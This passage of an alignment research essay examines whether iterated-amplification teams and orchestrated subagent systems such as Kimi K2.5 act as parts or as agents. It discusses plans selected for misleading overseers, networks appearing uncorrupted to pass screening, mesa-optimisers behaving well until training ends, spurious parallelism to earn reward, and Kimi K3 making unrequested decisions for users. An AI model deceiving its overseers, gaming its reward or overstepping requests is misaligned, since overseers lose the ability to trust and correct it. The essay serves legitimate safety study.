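3. The direction test: do copies push in a common direction? The experimenter collects the errors of many copies on questions with known answers and checks whether they favour one outcome, such as larger projects.
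4. The replacement test: can another system of equal skill take over a node's work without changing how the rest of the team behaves?

No single result shows whether the later system is made of parts or of agents. An agent that recognised the aim test could give the same answer as a part, and copies can push in the same direction because they share a mistake.

If A[0] has random weights, H ignores the helpers in the first round and works alone. H's notes and lookups then explain the answer, except for judgments that H never wrote down. H is the only agent in the team, and the scheme relies on H's aims. If A[0] is instead a pretrained language model, the first-round team already contains capable helpers that nobody fully understands.

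By the fifth round, the team answering σ³²(1) in the permutation task asks A[4] for σ¹⁶(1), gets 9, asks for σ¹⁶(9), gets 10, and reports 10. If an experimenter changes the first reply to 6, H asks for σ¹⁶(6) and reports 4, so the messages do determine the answer. But they show only the last doubling, from σ¹⁶ to σ³². They don't show how A[4] gets σ¹⁶, and a lookup table could replace A[4] without changing any of them.

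For a transit plan, the results are less clear. A reader can check that the plan follows from the helpers' forecasts but can't check where the forecasts come from. Replacing the helpers is harder too, because H' has adapted to the current ones. A new helper that was just as accurate but expressed doubt differently might lead H' to a different plan.

| Test | First-round team with random helpers | Fifth-round team |
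|---|---|---|
| Messages explain the answer | Yes, except for H's unwritten judgments | Only for the last step |
| Outputs serve a wider aim | Only H's | Unknown |
| Copies push in a common direction | No, since H ignores them | Probably, because copies share errors |
| Others can replace a part | The helpers, but not H | Yes for permutations, doubtful for open questions |

### The case for parts

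When a copy learns by imitation, training only makes it more likely to give the answer that the team gave. A copy that estimates passengers for a tram line gets no reward if the city builds the line, and nothing in the procedure directly rewards it for caring about the city's decision. It also keeps no memory of the call, so it can't follow up on its estimate the next day.

Christiano bases his case on this absence of reward. In replies printed in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he denies arguing that a system of aligned neurons must be aligned. He writes that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and attributes it to specific optimisation pressures. He wants to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He calls the nodes agents himself, so his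 case doesn't require them to be mere parts, but it does require that neither they nor the combined team have harmful aims.

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services can be highly capable without being an agent. One service might design circuits and another test them, each with a limited task, and the collection need not pursue any goal of its own. A collection can lack a goal even if every member is a rational agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do what is best for themselves and reach a result that both like less than mutual cooperation, so the pair is not maximising any sensible joint goal.

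Drexler claims that composed services *need not* form an agent, though some may. He also relies on differences between systems to make collusion difficult, and copies of A[4] have no such differences. His claim therefore supports iterated amplification less than it supports a market of separately developed services. It does mean that we can't infer that a team has goals just because it is very capable.

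Another argument for the parts description is practical. A commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* who was working with Ought, an organisation that studied how to decompose questions, liked that HCH divides work into tasks people can understand. If such a system became powerful, researchers could look inside it and find where a problem started. They could also isolate its moral judgments as specific questions and test those thoroughly. The commenter acknowledged that distillation makes this messier.

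### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's objection starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols that let the room produce fluent replies in Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky argues instead that the system may well understand Chinese, but that the person inside then has no influence over its replies, and can't even express a preference about which restaurant to order from.

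When Yudkowsky pressed him to describe an undistilled team, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass along the phone numbers of others, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and thought Christiano found the name amusing but not inappropriate. People apply their good intentions to things they understand. If only the whole bureaucracy understands what it is doing, it isn't obvious how its members' good intentions could affect the result.

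Yudkowsky gives an example from engineering. Suppose each member of the bureaucracy arrives knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses advanced calculus and has no everyday analogy. Yudkowsky doesn't see how they could do this unless they were blindly operating a program for a smarter mind, like an immortal dog trained to run a computer. Even if members could refuse to write a symbol, they wouldn't know when to refuse, because they couldn't tell whether the method was serving a good or a bad purpose.

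Christiano answers that people who think for only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers, and suggests running the experiment on tasks where he and Yudkowsky expect different results. But he accepts the main point, that a team of aligned members can carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". Amplification works only if teams can become more capable without doing this. He thinks the disagreement is about how far people can decompose intellectual work.

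The bureaucracy example shows that good members don't guarantee a good whole, but it doesn't show that the whole has an aim. A large office can calculate next year's tram timetable without anyone understanding the full calculation, and the calculation doesn't need an aim of its own. The danger arises when the work that nobody understands includes a search. Yudkowsky imagines a bureaucracy so large that it amounts to a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps those the members approve of and varies them. Each member only judges which candidate looks better, but the process selects for whatever wins approval, and it can find ways to win approval that no member would recognise as manipulation.

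### Selection by an H who means well

H can create such a search by accident. In the scenario Armstrong describes, stopping at the first acceptable plan makes each new network better at getting H's approval.

A simple calculation shows how fast this could go. Suppose 1% of the plans in the first round play down their costs, and H is twice as likely to accept one of these as an honest plan. H reads plans in random order and stops at the first acceptable one, and the next network reproduces the kinds of plan that H accepted. The odds of a misleading plan then double every round:

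odds after n rounds = 2ⁿ × 1/99.

Misleading plans make up 24% of the total after five rounds and 91% after ten. If H were ten times as likely to accept a misleading plan as any other plan, they would make up 99% after four rounds. Reading every plan and choosing at random among the acceptable ones wouldn't help, because the odds of a misleading plan would still double each round. H has to get better at recognising misleading plans, which brings the ratio of acceptance rates closer to 1.

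H might also screen out networks that seem corrupted. Armstrong replies that this selects for networks that look uncorrupted. Some of these will be sound, but a corrupted network might find it easier than an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints". He expects the same problem with any imperfect test for preserved alignment, since selection over many rounds favours whatever scores well on the test. He thinks people could easily patch the loopholes he describes, but doubts they would know when they had found them all.

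The pressure can also come from H's decisions. Armstrong imagines an H who trusts the current helpers but not the people who will run later teams. This H asks the helpers which wording will persuade those people, and which tasks to delay or rush. H may have good motives, such as preventing a gradual drift in values. But the next network learns from these answers, so its training includes manipulation.

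None of this requires a network to have an aim. It might have learned only a habit of opening plans with the benefits, because such plans are accepted more easily. Replacing H would help to tell the habit from an aim. If the new H dislikes plans that open with the benefits, a network with a fixed habit will keep writing them, while one that is trying to get its plans accepted will change tactics.

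### A shared bias without collusion

Armstrong warns that a bias shared by the copies can steer H even if the copies don't conspire. Adding more copies doesn't reduce this bias. Suppose 100 copies estimate the cost of a tunnel, each with an independent error of about 20% and a shared bias that makes the estimates 5% too low on average. Averaging the estimates reduces the independent error to 20%/√100 = 2% but leaves the 5% bias unchanged. A larger team therefore makes the bias larger relative to the independent error, but H can't detect it without knowing the true cost.

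The direction test can't distinguish a team with a shared bias from a team of agents that all want the tunnel, because both fail it. Preventing the copies from communicating might not distinguish them either. A shared bias affects every copy without communication, and copies of one network might also coordinate without it, since each would reach the same conclusion about what to do.

H might learn more by correcting the estimates. Suppose H learns about the 5% and raises every estimate to compensate. A fixed bias then does no further harm, but copies that want the tunnel and know about the correction have a reason to lower their estimates again. Whether the cause is a bias or a motive makes no difference to H's original decision, since the tunnel looks too cheap either way.

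### Networks that learn to search

A network could also acquire an aim in training, even if the team's answers never reward one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes training as a search among possible networks for one that scores well. The search may find a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches among possible outputs for those that best meet some objective. Its objective is whatever training happened to produce, and may match the intended one only on the training examples.

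They illustrate when this is likely with a simple model. Suppose training has an amount P of optimisation power to spend and has to prepare a network for N different situations. It spends x on giving the network a general search process, which improves performance by f(x) in every situation. It divides the rest among the situations. Training then does best with the x that maximises

(P − x)/N + f(x).

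With N situations, spending one more unit on search takes 1/N away from each, so it is worthwhile if the search process improves by more than 1/N. That threshold is 0.1 for ten situations and 0.0001 for 10,000. Iterated amplification adds harder and more varied questions every round, which favours a general search process over many separate habits. Distillation also favours search, because a short procedure that searches for a good transit plan may fit into a network more easily than the answers for thousands of cities.

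A network that searches isn't necessarily an agent in the sense used here. It could look for the best tram route, return it and have nothing left to pursue. Hubinger and his co-authors are most worried about an objective that extends beyond the current training step. If the network also understands that training would change this objective, and expects that threat to end eventually, it has a reason to behave well until then. Their argument shows how an agent could arise inside a node whose training looks harmless from outside, but gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

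Christiano's argument that the later system is made of parts is based on the pressures developers build into the scheme, while the argument that it is made of agents is based on pressures nobody intended. Researchers can't rule out unintended pressures by inspecting the training objective, so they need to run experiments on the trained system. Current systems provide some of what those experiments require.

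### Models that call copies of themselves

The system in *Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, keeps the tree of calls that distillation discards. It stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model, the root, only the text's length and opening. The root writes code that searches the text, extracts passages and sends them with questions to other model calls. The replies stay in variables, and the root receives only shortened printouts of them.

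Most of the experiments used existing models without further training. The researchers also trained two small models to act as the root:

- For a model with eight billion parameters, they first had a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder, work through 750 tasks, which gave 2,250 runs. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one step, then trained the small model to imitate the root's steps in about 1,000 of the rest. Its performance rose by a median of 28% across four unrelated tasks.
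- A model with four billion parameters learned by reinforcement learning on a task in which it had to find and reproduce particular passages, so that a program could check its answers. It trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) and also improved on texts of up to a million.

In the first case, the researchers trained for splitting up a task but not for answering the resulting questions, because they reasoned that any good general model can already answer them. In the terms of the 2018 procedure, they trained H' and left X unchanged.

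Everything that passes between calls is code or text that a developer can read, but it doesn't always explain the answer. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users whose questions fell into certain categories. It used sub-calls to classify the questions, worked out the pairs and stored a finished list. It then repeated the process five more times and gave a different answer, which was wrong. Somebody who read only the sub-calls would have expected the stored list to be the answer.

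A broader version of the message test removes the sub-calls altogether. On a task of classifying thousands of short questions, GPT-5's score fell from 56% to 36% without them. On questions about software, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 56% to 66% without them. How much the messages matter therefore depends on the task and the model.

Instructions can make the answer depend more on the messages. For a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2, acting as the root, to do no mathematics itself. It had to split each problem into self-contained questions, pass them on, check every reply and assemble the final answer only from checked replies. It solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 50.6% as a root without these instructions and 38.7% working alone. Similar advice made GPT-5.2 worse when it worked alone, so the benefit seems to come from solving the parts separately.

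This is close to a composition of parts by the message test. No call receives the whole problem, but the root does, unlike in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, and a developer can follow the root's plan. Each reply still comes from a large network that nobody can interpret, and the developer can rely only on the root's checks.

Replacing the model that handles the sub-calls works well. In the main GPT-5 experiments, the root was GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered its questions, though the two had not been trained to work together. Replacing the root is harder, because instructions written for one model may not suit another. When the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder the instructions they had written for GPT-5, it made thousands of calls for simple tasks, and they had to add a warning against this.

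The published experiments include no aim test or direction test. Each sub-call starts fresh and sees only its own prompt, so there is little opportunity to pursue a plan across calls. A common direction across calls is more plausible. In one successful run, GPT-5 found the name of a beauty-pageant winner through a sub-call, then confirmed it by sending the same article to the same model again. If that model tended to misread such articles, the second call would probably have repeated the mistake.

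More levels of calls don't reliably make the system easier to follow. GPT-5's score on the task of listing pairs rose from 58% with one level of sub-calls to 76% with three. Qwen3-Coder's score on the classification task fell from 48% to 32%, which the researchers attribute to programming mistakes that spread into the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion produced redundant sub-calls and badly formatted answers. Redundant calls make the record longer without helping a reader understand what the system did.

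A developer can also read more than the calling model can. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model opens a separate context for each subproblem, works there and returns only the answer. A developer can save the complete sequence, but the calling model never sees the work behind the answer. In iterated amplification, the team is supposed to be the overseer, so it would need the complete record and enough time to read it.

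### Models trained to direct subagents

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct many subagents at once. A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions and tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how one copy of the model, the orchestrator, splits a task, creates subagents and combines their results. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator.

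This arrangement looks like an amplification step in which a newer network takes the role of H and its predecessors are the helpers. Moonshot chose it because a team's result is a poor measure of how well each member did. The final answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even though most subagents did well, so training every member on the final result would reward some mistakes and punish some good work.

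The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf.

The last term measures how well the team did the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it otherwise tended to settle into doing everything itself. This reward led to what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The middle term counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts.

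Spurious parallelism is a small, visible case of the optimisation pressure that Christiano wants to avoid. The orchestrator's messages looked like a decomposition, but training had shaped them to earn reward. Someone who counted the subagents and read their assignments could mistake the result for a genuine division of work. This behaviour doesn't prove that the orchestrator had an aim, since a learned habit of creating subagents would look the same.

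Moonshot also limits the time a team may take, counting only the slowest subagent in each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t).

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 20, the stage counts as 21 steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 10 steps reduces the count to 11. Training therefore favours splits that save time, whereas H would choose a split because it made sense to H. A fast split may also be easy to understand, but the reward doesn't require it.

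The method works well on broad searches. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many items from different sources, using subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

K2.5's design puts it at a disadvantage on the message test. Its subagents keep their own working memory and return only the outputs relevant to the task. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator has to judge each result without seeing how the subagent reached it. Moonshot could save the full records for people to inspect.

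There is partial evidence that the subagents can be replaced. Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones, which suggests that the orchestrator can work with different subagents. But training continued after the switch, so the orchestrator had a chance to adapt to the larger ones. A proper replacement test would change only the subagents, after training had ended.

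Whether the orchestrator has aims and whether the subagents do are separate questions. This stage of training doesn't reward a subagent for influencing the orchestrator, because nothing the subagent does can change the subagent's own weights. That supports calling it a part. But those weights came from earlier training that included reinforcement learning on long tasks. If Moonshot used a trained orchestrator as the subagent for a later model, habits the orchestrator learned from the reward would enter every node. Moonshot already trains K2.5 partly on answers from earlier Kimi models, so some traits can also pass on this way.

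The announcement of a later model, Kimi K3, includes a warning relevant to the aim test. Kimi (2026) says that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request, attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks, and recommends giving K3 explicit limits. An output that goes beyond its question isn't proof of a separate aim, since K3 may be trying too hard to finish what the user asked for. But an unrequested decision can have far greater effects when it comes from the orchestrator of a large team than from a single node. In one example, K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. The announcement doesn't explain how K3 learned to direct them.

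Other developers disclose even less about this kind of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that K2.5 was the only public industrial system it covered whose developer explicitly says it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also let models work in parallel or use subagents, but the survey doesn't treat their documentation as evidence of such training. Like K2.5, the research system *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for good results, low cost and well-formed, executable plans.

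### How outside rewards change the comparison

| System | What training changes | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 procedure | X and H' | The team's answers for X, H's decisions for H' |
| Recursive GPT-5 | Nothing | No additional training |
| Recursive model, eight billion parameters | The root's steps | A larger model's runs, filtered by benchmark score |
| Recursive model, four billion parameters | The model acting as root | Answers that a program can check |
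| Kimi K2.5 with subagents | The orchestrator | Results of tasks, with temporary rewards for using subagents |
| E³-Orch | The orchestrator | Results, cost and completeness of plans |

All the trained systems below the first row use some outside measure of success. Even the one that learned by imitation does, since a benchmark decided which runs it could imitate. If an orchestrator divides a search badly and misses the answer, the reward falls, and training can correct the orchestrator even if every model in the team rates the work as good. A fifth-round team has only its own ratings to correct it. K2.5's success shows that a network can learn to split tasks when somebody outside the team can score the results, but not that splitting tasks is enough to keep a team working toward the intended goal.

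The outside reward also makes the orchestrator more like an agent than X would be. X learns to give the team's answer to one question, whereas the orchestrator learns, across many tasks, to choose a series of actions for their effect on a later result. Christiano's argument that the scheme avoids harmful pressure doesn't cover this kind of training. Finding aims in an orchestrator would therefore be weak evidence that a network trained purely by imitation has them, though it would be more relevant to the version in which the network trains for the overseer's approval.

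The difference shrinks on tasks that no program can score. For these, *Kimi K2.5* uses language models to grade answers by Moonshot's own criteria for qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. Moonshot uses several sets of criteria to make the graders harder to exploit. A network then judges which answers are good, as in iterated amplification, and training favours whatever it accepts.
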